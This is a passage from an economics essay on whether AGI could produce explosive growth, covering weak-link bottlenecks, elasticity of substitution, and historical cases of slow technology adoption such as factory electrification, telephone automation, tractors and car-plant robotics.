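Binder's growth rates assume that machines can do every job involved in making more machines. Suppose they could do every job except inspecting turbine blades. A factory with a hundred times as many casting robots would still ship no more turbines until it hired more human inspectors. Economists call a task like inspection a weak link because, when tasks complement each other, the scarcest one limits output.

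How much a scarce input limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If the price of one input rises by 1% relative to another, producers use about σ% less of it relative to the other. At σ = 0 they cannot economise at all, just as a bicycle needs two wheels however expensive wheels become. At σ = 1 they cut back only enough to keep spending the same share of their budget on it. Below 1, the scarce input takes a growing share of spending as the others become more abundant, and even an unlimited supply of the others produces only a limited amount.

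### The ceiling on output

The standard formula for total output *Y* from many tasks, where *y* is the amount done of each task, is:

*Y* = (average of *y*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Imagine that people do every task and that each *y* starts at 1, so *Y* is also 1. Machines then take over all but a share *β* of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them. With σ below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the terms for those tasks shrink to zero. Only the human tasks still count:

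*Y* = *h* × *β*^(−σ/(1−σ))

Here *h* is the amount of human work in each remaining task, compared with before. If nobody can change jobs, *h* stays at 1 and output can rise by a factor of *β*^(−σ/(1−σ)). If everyone moves into the remaining tasks, *h* becomes 1/*β* and the factor is *β*^(−1/(1−σ)). With 5% of tasks left to people, the ceilings are:

| σ | Nobody can move | Workers in the remaining tasks double | Everyone can move |
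|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | No rise | 2-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 7-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 40-fold | 400-fold |

Much of the disagreement about weak links comes from whether workers are assumed to move to the tasks machines can't do. Jones and Tonetti assume they stay put. With their σ of 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if people have to do 5% of tasks forever. Binder says that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. His figure is higher, even though it corresponds to a σ near 0 and so allows less substitution between tasks, because he lets all workers move.

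The choice also affects nearer-term estimates. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software, which is now about 2% of GDP, would raise output by 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3. If machines did unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by only 18%. But that estimate leaves the displaced workers, who earn half of all pay, idle. If they moved into the remaining jobs, doubling the staff there, and the machinery there doubled too, output would be about 2.4 times today's.

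Over a few months, the formula without movement is more accurate, because an accountant cannot quickly become an electrician. Over ten years, many accountants could make that change, especially with an AI teaching them on the job.

### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast tasks passed from people to machines in US private business from 1950 to 2023, farming from 1950 to 2021, and four other industries from 1987 to 2017. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 or more essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one by various dates. They call this a "heroic measurement". By ChatGPT's estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, 1.7% of the remaining human tasks passed to machines each year.

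The next step was to separate automation from other sources of growth in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. Switching to a machine adds nothing at first, because a firm switches when the machine becomes just as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. So:

productivity growth = improvement in people and everything else + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

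For private business this is roughly −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or 1.2% a year. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, and this gap accounts for all the growth. To get these figures, Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, and vice versa.

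They also estimated how much growth the country would have lost if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any more tasks.

| Sector | Human tasks automated each year | Productivity growth per year | Share of growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 4.2% | 12.8% | 20% |
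| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 57% |
| Retail, from 1987 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 50% |

The figures for private business support the weak-link argument. Improving machines at the tasks they already did would have achieved little without a steady supply of newly automated tasks. But this result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half that estimate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that machines improved much faster than people.

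### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future with a model in which research produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the richer economy pays for more research. In the model, people get 0.5% better at their own tasks each year, and the economy always invests 20% of its output, far less than in Binder's faster scenarios.

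They set σ at 0.3, partly because one survey of the evidence found an average of 0.3 for substitution between labour and capital. Evidence from computers also fits a low value. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet computers' share of US income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

| | If machines improve as in private business | If all machines improve as computers have |
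|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Result by 2060 | Incomes 13% above the old trend | Infinite income, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income is a sign that the model lacks physical limits. In the slower version, it makes no visible difference for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of tasks for ever. Growth does keep speeding up. In the middle case, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth rises towards 19% a year but takes a very long time to get there.

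The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes the slow growth almost entirely to the low elasticity. But the January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper used a higher elasticity (σ = 0.5), and incomes in 2060 were still only 19% above trend. Jones and Tonetti changed other settings between the two versions, so the comparison is rough, but a higher elasticity alone does not seem to produce explosive growth soon.

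The true elasticity could also change as machines become more abundant. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to a forecast of very large gains from automating remote work, argues that an elasticity measured in today's economy cannot show whether a bottleneck exists. For example, a building firm might replace some site visits with video calls, but calls cannot replace the physical work of pouring a foundation. The same caution applies to an estimate of 0.3, because it comes from much smaller changes than the arrival of AGI.

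### How fast the last tasks would have to go

The ceiling formula gives a simple way to compare these forecasts with Binder's. Suppose machines are unlimited, workers can move freely, and machines take over the remaining human tasks at a rate of *x* per year. The ceiling then rises at:

growth rate = *x* / (1 − σ)

With σ at 0.3 and *x* at 1.7%, the rate in private business since 1950, growth is 2.4% a year. If *x* were 4.2%, as in the computer industry, growth would be 6%. For the economy to double every two years, *x* would need to be about 24%, or 14 times the historical rate.

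There are good reasons to expect AI to automate tasks faster than the historical rate. Engineers had to invent a separate machine for threshing grain, painting cars and most other tasks, whereas a robot that could learn any manual job would take over thousands of tasks at once. Bayesian Investor expects such robots around the end of this decade and economic growth of at least 30% by 2040. He points out that the data in the study end between 2017 and 2023, so they capture little of recent AI's effect. In robot tests from 2026, however, the best systems still failed at many household jobs. He may be right that more computing and data will fix this, but nobody has yet shown it for the full range of factory and building work.

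Another reason to expect a faster rate is that companies would invest in relieving shortages. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in the Jones and Tonetti model a new idea improves machines at every task they can do. In practice, if wiring work were delaying factories everywhere, a robot that could do it would be extremely valuable. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, since investment can increase their numbers, but concedes that such changes are far easier to propose than to model.

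Adoption could also come in jumps. The economics paper in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) studies production in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others. If a product takes 20 steps and each goes right 99% of the time, 82% of the products are good. If one of those steps goes right only half the time, 41% are good. Automating one step therefore changes how profitable it is to automate the others, and firms may have to automate several together even if machines improve smoothly. Years of slow adoption would then be a poor guide to the pace of the next few.

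### How much time freed workers could buy

Binder's main reply is that a few tasks machines could not do would matter little at first, because workers freed from all the others could do them. He expects that automation would cover the remaining tasks by the time production had grown 20-fold.

The transition model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* gives an idea of how long that would take. In its fastest version, energy output reaches eight times its starting level in 4.9 years. If it then doubled about once a year, it would reach 20 times that level just over six years from the start. If the economy invests half its output and new plant takes six months to start work, energy output takes 6.6 years to quadruple, and would take about 12 years to rise 20-fold if each later doubling took as long as the second. Engineers would therefore have between six and 12 years to automate the last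 tasks, which looks like enough for most of them, given that there would be far more AI researchers and robots than today.

But Binder's 20-fold figure applies only if people still do one in 20 of their current tasks. Jones and Tonetti count all tasks, and machines already do 81% of them. If the human share of all tasks fell from 19% to 5%, 3.8 times as many people would be available for each remaining task. With no substitution, output could then rise only 3.8-fold, just under two doublings.

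The industries that build capital goods would also reach their limits sooner than the economy as a whole. Construction's share of output is about four times as large in Binder's fastest-growing mix as it is today, so if total output grew 20-fold, construction would grow about 83-fold. Even if each building took only a twentieth of the human work it takes today, the industry would need four times as many workers. The machinery industry would need nearly 16 times as many. Both could recruit from the rest of the economy, but they would have to train millions of people in a few years.

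High pay could also help remove a weak link. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines that do all work can be built at some price, however high, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. Suppose a robot can do an electrician's job for $500 an hour. Nobody would use it while electricians charged $50, but a severe enough shortage of electricians would push their rates past $500, and builders would switch. Adding more robots could then end the shortage. This does not help with a task that no machine can do at any price.

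### Work that growth does not need

Jones and Tonetti's list of jobs that could stay human for decades includes comforting a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal, playing professional sport, and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only negotiating deals and rewiring buildings have much to do with making steel or robots. The others, like Binder's doctors and babysitters, do not affect how fast an automated industrial sector can grow.

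Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build machines without people, while consumer goods still require human labour. In one special case, consumption grows at a fixed fraction of machinery's growth rate. If that fraction is a third and machinery grows by 60% a year, consumption grows by 20%. If people and machines are harder to substitute for each other in making consumer goods than this case assumes, living standards could improve slowly while the number of factories doubled every year or two.

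In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) makes a related distinction between bottleneck work, which the economy must have in order to keep growing, and supplementary work (which he called accessory work in an earlier draft), which it can do without. He assumes that AGI could do all economically valuable work with enough computing power. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. The economy then grows in line with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

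In this account, wages approach the value of the computing needed to do the same job, so they do not necessarily collapse. If that computing could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, a person who did the job would earn about $20 an hour.

Jones and Tonetti make every task essential to one total, which leaves out Restrepo's distinction. A shortage of kindergarten teachers can hold down GDP without delaying a steelworks. But Restrepo's result concerns the long run and assumes from the start that machines can do the bottleneck work, so it does not predict when they will be able to. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) describes the earlier stage, when machines do only some steps of a complex task. Demand for people in the remaining steps rises, and their scarcity limits growth until machines can do the whole task.

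### Why Acemoglu expects so little

The economist Daron Acemoglu gives a much smaller estimate than any of these. As Jones and Tonetti report, he suggested in 2024 that AI might raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, which would raise productivity by less than 1% in total. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over ten years.

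Binder criticises an estimate of about 1% of GDP by an unnamed Nobel laureate, evidently Acemoglu, for essentially assuming that AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. That assumption is already out of date. According to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026. Acemoglu's figure may be a fair estimate of what firms could gain from the chatbots of 2023, but it is not evidence of how an economy with AGI would grow.

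### The best candidates in industry

A task is most likely to delay an automated sector if machines do it badly, every new plant needs it, and few people can learn it quickly.

Mining is probably the least worrying of these tasks. Binder puts it at about 1% of output, so even a large increase in its workforce would need a small share of the workers freed elsewhere. A shortage of particular metals could matter more. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would use much less gold long before its price rose that far, but it has important uses in electronics.

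In construction, digging and lifting look easier to automate than the finishing work. Binder expects self-driving excavators and cranes to do much of the digging and lifting. Electricians, for example, have to pull flexible cable through awkward spaces and join it to fittings that differ from one building to the next. Google DeepMind's previous robot model had similar trouble and was far worse at screwing in a light bulb than at unscrewing one. Rewiring an old building is especially hard, though an automated sector could mostly avoid it by putting up new buildings.

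Maintenance is a stronger candidate, because the work grows with the number of machines and each fault can be different. If one technician could look after 50 robots (an illustrative figure), the 20 million robots that Binder's transition model reaches after about four years would need 400,000 technicians, and 300 million would need six million. These numbers are manageable if an AI can diagnose the fault and talk a newcomer through the repair, but would be much harder to reach if each technician needed years of practice. The shortage of specialised workers in gas-turbine manufacturing in 2026 suggests that some industrial skills take a long time to pass on, even when companies have full order books.

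Chip making may be the most serious case, because it combines scarce skills with very complicated equipment. In the 2026 discussion of Binder's estimates, one commenter thought chips could become the main limit, perhaps after the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder was sceptical, but said he had not investigated the question in detail.

AGI should be good at the knowledge-based parts of chip making, such as working out why a batch has failed. People might still have to install and repair the equipment. If those jobs required long training, so that the number of qualified people could only double every three years, and little else could substitute for them, the number of chip plants could not grow any faster, however many robots needed chips.

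## How long past automation took to replace older methods

Even when a machine can do a job well, firms may take decades to install it. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, cite a survey of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. Hybrid maize took only 4 to 12 years, depending on the region, and farmers who bought the new seed had to change little else. The diffusion camp expects AI to follow the slower pattern. Whether it does will depend on what caused the earlier delays and whether AGI would remove those causes.

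### Electric motors in old factories

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned steel shafts along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks: machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, all the shafting turned all day however few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

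American manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1883. At first they put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so the direct saving was less than 1% of those costs.

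Giving every machine its own motor brought a much larger gain. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order the work required and extend the factory without rehanging the shafts. The clear ceiling left room for better lighting and overhead cranes. An engineer who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

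The next table compares the spread of motors with manufacturing productivity, using figures from Devine. Both productivity columns are indexed to 1879 = 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Motors supplied more than half the power by 1919, but productivity rose fastest in the following decade. From 1919 to 1929, manufacturers increased output by 64% with only 8% more capital and 5% fewer working hours. Devine thinks individual motors became the most common arrangement only after the First World War, which would explain the timing. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, the economic historian Paul David and his coauthor Wright do not think technology alone accounts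 for the surge. David had already used the episode in *Computer and Dynamo* to explain why computers seemed to be doing so little for productivity.

Several things delayed the rebuilding. Toolmakers still designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to individual motors. Many small firms had no cheap source of electricity until the utilities expanded in the 1910s. Few manufacturers wanted to write off working equipment, although a firm building a new plant could design it around motors from the start. One shoe factory in Maine kept its shafts until 1962.

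Electricity nevertheless overtook steam without much scrapping. Between 1909 and 1919, the total capacity for driving machinery grew from 18.6 to 29.4 million horsepower, while the part that was not electric stayed at nearly 14 million. Practically all the growth was in motors. (This somewhat exaggerates the change, because machines with their own motors need more horsepower in total than machines that share one.)

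The non-electric share fell from 75% to 47% in those ten years because total capacity grew by 58%. In an economy that doubled every two years, the same fall would take about 16 months, even if no old plants closed. Long-lived plants would therefore do little to slow a fast-growing sector that builds its own.

### What people had learned about steam

Manufacturers kept expanding their use of steam after electric motors became available. Steam's share of factory power rose from about 50% in 1869 to 80% in 1899. Atkeson and Kehoe (2006), in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, attribute this to the experience people had built up running steam-powered plants.

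In one model of technology adoption, a new plant has the latest design but no experience, and it becomes more productive as its staff learn. An old plant with decades of experience can therefore outperform a new one with a better design. Its owner switches only when the new design is good enough to make up for the lost experience. Plants with little experience switch early and the best-run old plants switch last, so adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again.

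Atkeson and Kehoe measure learning by how much plants grow, since a more productive plant can profitably employ more people and equipment. In American data for 1988, 20-year-old plants together employed more than seven times as many people as new ones. With this much learning, new technology in their model takes 46 years to reach half of output. Electric power took about 50 years, counting from 1869. When they remove average learning from the model, the new technology reaches half of output in only four years.

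The difference is striking, but the comparison is not clean, because the random changes in plants' productivity also had to be five times as variable for the version without learning to settle down. Plants may also grow for reasons other than learning, such as a gradual increase in customers. Still, a second version with less learning, based on other researchers' estimates, gives six years, so the result seems to depend heavily on how much experience an owner would have to give up.

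AGI could reduce that loss considerably. In the model, each plant learns only from its own experience, but AI systems that run many plants could copy what one plant learned to all the others. This would help later plants more than the first of each kind. For example, shared experience could not have revealed the flaws in QuantumScape's ceramic before anyone tried to make it in quantity.

When an economy grows quickly, people also have less time to build up experience with old methods. In the model, new technologies take 72 years to reach half of output if the economy has been growing by 1.5% a year, but 21 years if it has been growing by 3.5%. The long transition from steam is therefore a poor guide to an economy where designs already change every few years.

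### Why telephone operators lasted until 1978

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, and it replaced its last local operators in 1978. The delay is surprising because AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had studied automatic switches for years. Feigenbaum and Gross used company archives and census records to find out why automation took so long in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021).

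AT&T had a good reason to automate, because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. Among *n* subscribers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 telephones has about a billion. Operators in large cities needed more switchboards and made more mistakes, and by the 1920s operators made up over half of AT&T's workforce.

Besides plugging in wires, telephone operators looked up numbers, helped callers whose connections had failed, timed calls and wrote out the billing tickets. Before a machine could replace them, AT&T had to change its telephones, directories, buildings and accounts, and persuade regulators to accept new prices. Callers in big cities also had to give the name of an exchange, which they could not enter on a dial that had only numbers, so AT&T printed letters beside the numbers.

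Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a company might refuse to automate a single task in a system like this. Suppose automating the switching saves 10 cents per call, and automating the work around it saves another 10 cents, but automating only one creates a mismatch that costs 15 cents. Automating the switching alone would then make each call 5 cents more expensive, while automating both would save 20 cents, before the cost of the new equipment. A firm in this position may wait for years and then automate all the connected work at once.

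AT&T automated faster once it had worked out how to make the change. Dial telephones made up 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Its engineers had expected to need 70–80% fewer operators, but the number fell by just under half in smaller cities that switched before 1940, because operators still had to handle long-distance calls and enquiries.

The remaining exchanges took almost forty more years. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this to market size. By 1940 the switch to dialling had at least begun in 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample, but in only 7% of those ranked below the top 500. A small town had far fewer possible connections, so a machine saved less there.

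Market size cannot be the whole explanation, because independent companies had been using Strowger's switch in small rural exchanges where they could not staff a switchboard all night. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reports that Bell companies (AT&T's local subsidiaries) also used automatic switches in small markets until there was enough business to justify an operator. Bell managers preferred human operators for their flexibility and intelligence.

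Weak competition may have slowed AT&T as well. Feigenbaum and Gross note that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But the state ran both networks, so neither shows what competing companies would have done. Feigenbaum and Gross also argue that price regulation gave AT&T a reason to invest in equipment, and that with competition, each company would have had fewer customers to pay for it.

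AGI might have avoided many of these changes. In 1910, an AI that could talk to callers and control a pair of robot arms could have worked at the existing switchboard, finding numbers and writing tickets, and customers could have kept their old telephones. Strowger's switch required so many changes because it did only one part of the operator's job.

Such an AI would still have left AT&T with a switchboard designed for human arms. Like the first factory motors, it would have been quick to install but would have delivered only part of the gains of a redesigned system. AGI could therefore speed up the first savings much more than the largest ones.

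### Horses, tractors and farm wages

Farms had less to reorganise than factories or telephone exchanges, but tractors also spread slowly. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Tractors did not outnumber the animals until 1954, according to the farm broadcaster Oppold (2025).

That date makes the change look slower than it was, because one tractor could do the work of several horses. A farmer who planned to buy a tractor also had little reason to get rid of his horses while they were still healthy. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, treat the change as a problem of replacing capital and find that it was much faster than historians had generally thought.

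Farmers bought far more tractors in the 1940s than in the 1920s, although a mid-sized tractor cost about the same after inflation. Manuelli and Seshadri attribute the delay to changes in wages and in the tractors themselves. The quality of the average tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages hardly rose from 1910 to 1930, halved by 1934, then doubled in the 1940s. Horses needed more human labour than tractors did, so higher wages made horses much less attractive.

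In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, holding wages at their 1910 level leaves farms with about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s. Holding tractor quality at its 1910 level reduces the number far more. The price of horses has little effect, because feed and labour cost much more than the animal.

Manuelli and Seshadri's model closely follows the actual spread of tractors without including obstacles such as poor access to credit. This is good evidence that most farmers were not being irrational, but Manuelli and Seshadri chose the model's settings to match the numbers in 1910 and 1960, so only the path in between tests it. The model also does not explain why it took so long to make better tractors.

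Tractors improved partly by becoming able to do more jobs. Early models were useful mainly for a few tasks such as ploughing, and Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, finds that they spread quickly in those uses. They reached other crops and jobs only after manufacturers had made them more versatile. Robots could follow the same course, spreading quickly in warehouses but reaching construction and electrical work only once they have better hands.

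AGI could speed up the design of better machines, but rapid improvement also gives buyers a reason to wait. A farmer who expected next year's tractor to be much better would not want to buy this year's. Robot buyers could hold off too, unless robots paid for themselves so quickly that waiting cost more than it saved. Binder's robot, with its six-week payback, would earn back its price more than eight times in a year, so waiting a year to buy one at half the price would be a bad decision.

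Low wages could also slow the adoption of robots, as they slowed the adoption of tractors in the 1930s. If AI put many people out of work and halved manual wages, Binder's robot would pay for itself in 12 weeks instead of six, which would deter almost no buyers. Wages matter far more when robots are expensive to run, as those that rely on general-purpose language models still are.

### Car plants that automated too much at once

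Car companies have twice tried to automate whole plants at once instead of gradually. In the 1980s General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new factories and equipment, including many robots. Its Detroit-Hamtramck plant opened in 1985 and became notorious for robots that painted one another instead of the cars. The line often stopped while engineers looked for the fault.

General Motors had bought robots for a process it had not yet learned to run well. It could see a cheaper method at the plant it ran jointly with Toyota in Fremont, California. Fremont had much less automation, but Toyota had taught its workers to stop the line when something went wrong and remove the cause. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who compared plants in the late 1980s found that Fremont needed about 19 hours of labour to assemble a car, while an ordinary General Motors plant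 in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed about 31.

Tesla later took over the Fremont plant and made a similar mistake there and at its battery factory in Nevada. It planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, but made only about 2,400 in the whole of the last quarter. A robot meant to lay soft fibreglass mats on the battery packs kept failing to pick them up. Engineers eventually tested the car without the mats and found that it did not need them. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, admitted that the company had automated too much and wrote that "humans are underrated". Tesla tore out a complicated system of conveyors, hired more people and put up an extra assembly line in a tent. It reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June 2018.

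AGI would probably have helped both companies. It could have watched every machine, traced faults sooner and checked whether the mats were necessary before anyone built a robot to handle them. Robots that could cope with a crooked or floppy part would also have needed simpler equipment around them. But engineers would still have had to run the line to discover some of its faults. Tesla's delay of about six months would matter little in a transition that took decades, but it would be a serious setback in an economy that doubled every year.

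Chinese manufacturers have since gone further with automation. Factories in China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of those installed worldwide that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Xiaomi, a phone maker that started selling cars in 2024, says its Beijing car plant can make a car every 76 seconds. It also has a phone factory with a planned capacity of ten million phones a year, where some production runs without workers or lights.

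Companies usually describe this kind of automation process by process, which can make a whole plant seem more automated than it is. Robots do nearly all the welding in a modern car factory, but people still fit much of the wiring and interior, and others maintain the robots. BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, employed more than 900,000 people at the end of 2024 despite its highly automated plants.

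The Chinese plants do show that the limits General Motors and Tesla reached were not permanent. Manufacturers have kept automating the steps that machines do reliably and have left the rest to people. China also builds many new factories, so its engineers can often apply what they learned at the last one.

### The case that AI will spread slowly too

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have a similar history. Narayanan describes four stages: the invention of a method, the development of useful products, their early adoption, and the later adaptation of organisations and laws. Each has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in AI models would speed up only part of the process. He cites factory electrification as a technology that required businesses to reorganise.

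He also thinks slow adoption will hold back AI itself. Developers have already used most of what AI can learn from the internet, so future systems will have to learn by doing real work. But people will not let them do much of that work until they are reliable, which limits how much they can learn. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is partly a recommendation. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI system. Firms and governments decide where to use AI, and can move slowly if the risks are high. Such a forecast could be wrong because people chose to move faster, even if the obstacles were real.

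The adoption figures that Narayanan cites, which go back to a 2024 survey, show how wide but shallow use can be. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875%. These figures assume that AI makes an hour of work about 25% more productive:

productivity gain = share of hours that use AI × gain per hour

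If people used AI in half of all working hours and the gain per hour stayed the same, productivity would rise by 12.5%. That would be valuable, but far less than a doubling of output. A much larger effect would require AI that did the work itself.

The survey is therefore weak evidence about AGI. It measured how often people used the chatbots of 2024, which could do parts of a job but not all of it. The argument about learning by doing is more serious, because if AI has to learn that way, AGI itself could take longer to develop. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asks whether researchers could develop AGI away from ordinary work. If they could, slow adoption would not hold back AGI's abilities, although it could still delay its effects.

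### Would AGI be more like a new worker?

People who expect faster adoption compare AGI to a large number of skilled workers arriving at once. A factory that hires an experienced buyer or engineer does not have to rebuild anything, because the new employee reads the manuals, learns the software and asks colleagues how things are done. AGI could do the same, so the AI would do much of the adapting rather than the firm.

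The histories give this argument some support. Hybrid maize spread quickly because it fitted into existing farming. Feigenbaum and Gross say the same of antibiotics, which doctors could prescribe without changing how they practised. They also note that firms adopted AI fairly quickly for product recommendations and fraud detection, where it fitted into existing work, and more slowly for drug discovery, where it did not.

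Programming is the clearest recent example. AI can work in the same files as human programmers and use the same tests, and researchers at the leading AI companies handed most of their coding to it within a few years of the first useful models. But those companies understand AI better than anyone else, and they can usually reverse a bad change in minutes. The owner of a steelworks would have to be more cautious, because a mistake could ruin a furnace.

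The comparison with workers also fails in some respects. A new employee's mistakes affect one workplace, whereas a fault in an AI system could appear in thousands of factories on the same day. Insurers and regulators might therefore want longer trials for an AI than for a person, even if the AI performed better on average. AGI can start immediately in jobs that need no body, such as planning, purchasing and design, but manual jobs have to wait until somebody builds the robots.

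AGI could do more about the shortage of people who know how to install new equipment. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers, and to plan and install them for free, because few customers knew how to use them well. The company could only help as many customers as its engineers had time for. An AI company could offer the same kind of help to every factory at once, with a plan for each building and constant advice for the people carrying it out.

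Management might be harder to change. A manager whose department would be eliminated has good reason to find problems with the plan, and AGI cannot order the owners to overrule him. Strong enough pressure can overcome this resistance, as American carmakers' wartime conversion to weapons production showed. Competition could have the same effect in peacetime if new firms could get sites, permits and equipment, but it would work slowly in industries like the old telephone system, where customers had no other provider.

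An automated sector that built its own plants would not need to persuade these managers, because it would have no old departments to close. Similarly, during electrification, utilities found it easier to sell power to firms with new buildings than to firms that already had their own generators. The long delays of the past are therefore better evidence about how fast existing firms would convert than about how fast new ones could grow. For the first few years, though, the new sector would still buy turbines, machine tools and chips from existing firms, so slow change at those suppliers would delay it too.

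## What changes when production is no longer designed around people

An automated sector that built its own plants could leave out everything that today's plants include for their staff. Binder's one-year doubling time assumes that robots do people's current jobs using the same methods. Engineers starting afresh would design for cheap robot labour, unstaffed sites, and very high returns on investment. Allowing for such redesign roughly doubles the growth rate in Binder's later estimates.

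### What plants contain for their workers

A mining company buys lunch for its miners, runs a payroll and rents offices for its managers. Its trucks have cabs and dashboards. Factories have toilets, locker rooms, car parks, aisles wide enough to walk along, and guards around moving parts. Tools have handles, and designers put screws where a hand can reach them. Many plants stand idle at night because people prefer to work during the day.

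Binder removed items that serve people from his tables of American industry, row by row. He cut offices and shops completely. For warehouses, process buildings and vehicles, he assumed that leaving out things like bathrooms and driver's cabs would save 10%. He removed only part of the spending on lawyers, accountants and consultants, because a firm without employees still needs audits and a strategy.

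These cuts raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, which shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to nine and a half. Both rates include construction lags, assuming AGI builds as fast as Binder expects. The largest saving comes from offices, which can close as soon as AI does the office work. A factory with even one human technician still needs lighting, breathable air and a way out, so if people keep doing a few manual tasks for years, the factory savings will be delayed as well.

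### Humanoids and purpose-built machines

The main argument for humanoid robots is that they can work with equipment people already use. Forethought expects many of the first robots to be humanoid for this reason. A single humanoid design can also do many jobs, so manufacturers can make it in large numbers. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, according to Binder.

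Humanoid robots are often a poor choice when engineers can change the rest of the system. For automated deliveries, a driverless van makes more sense than a robot in the driver's seat. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats humanoids as a conservative assumption because better machines could only speed up growth.

Dexterous robot hands may matter less than they seem to. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Operators have also used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. In both cases a capable person made up for simple hardware, and AGI might do the same.

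Fast production may need machines that don't resemble a worker. *Toward deep automation* suggests that it could require many specialised machines that each make a single motion. Designing them and making their parts can be a costly bottleneck, which advanced AI could ease. Suppose a dedicated machine costs $50,000 and replaces ten humanoids costing $30,000 each. It saves $250,000, but if its design costs $1 million, a manufacturer has to build four to recover that. If AI cuts the design cost to $100,000, building even one is worthwhile.

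General-purpose robots would still be useful for irregular jobs. The newsletter calls some of these jobs among the hardest to automate but the least important, because they are infrequent. But even infrequent repairs seem important, since a rare fault can stop a whole production line. A plausible automated factory would have dedicated machines for repeated work and a few general-purpose robots to keep them running.

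### Running every plant like the best ones

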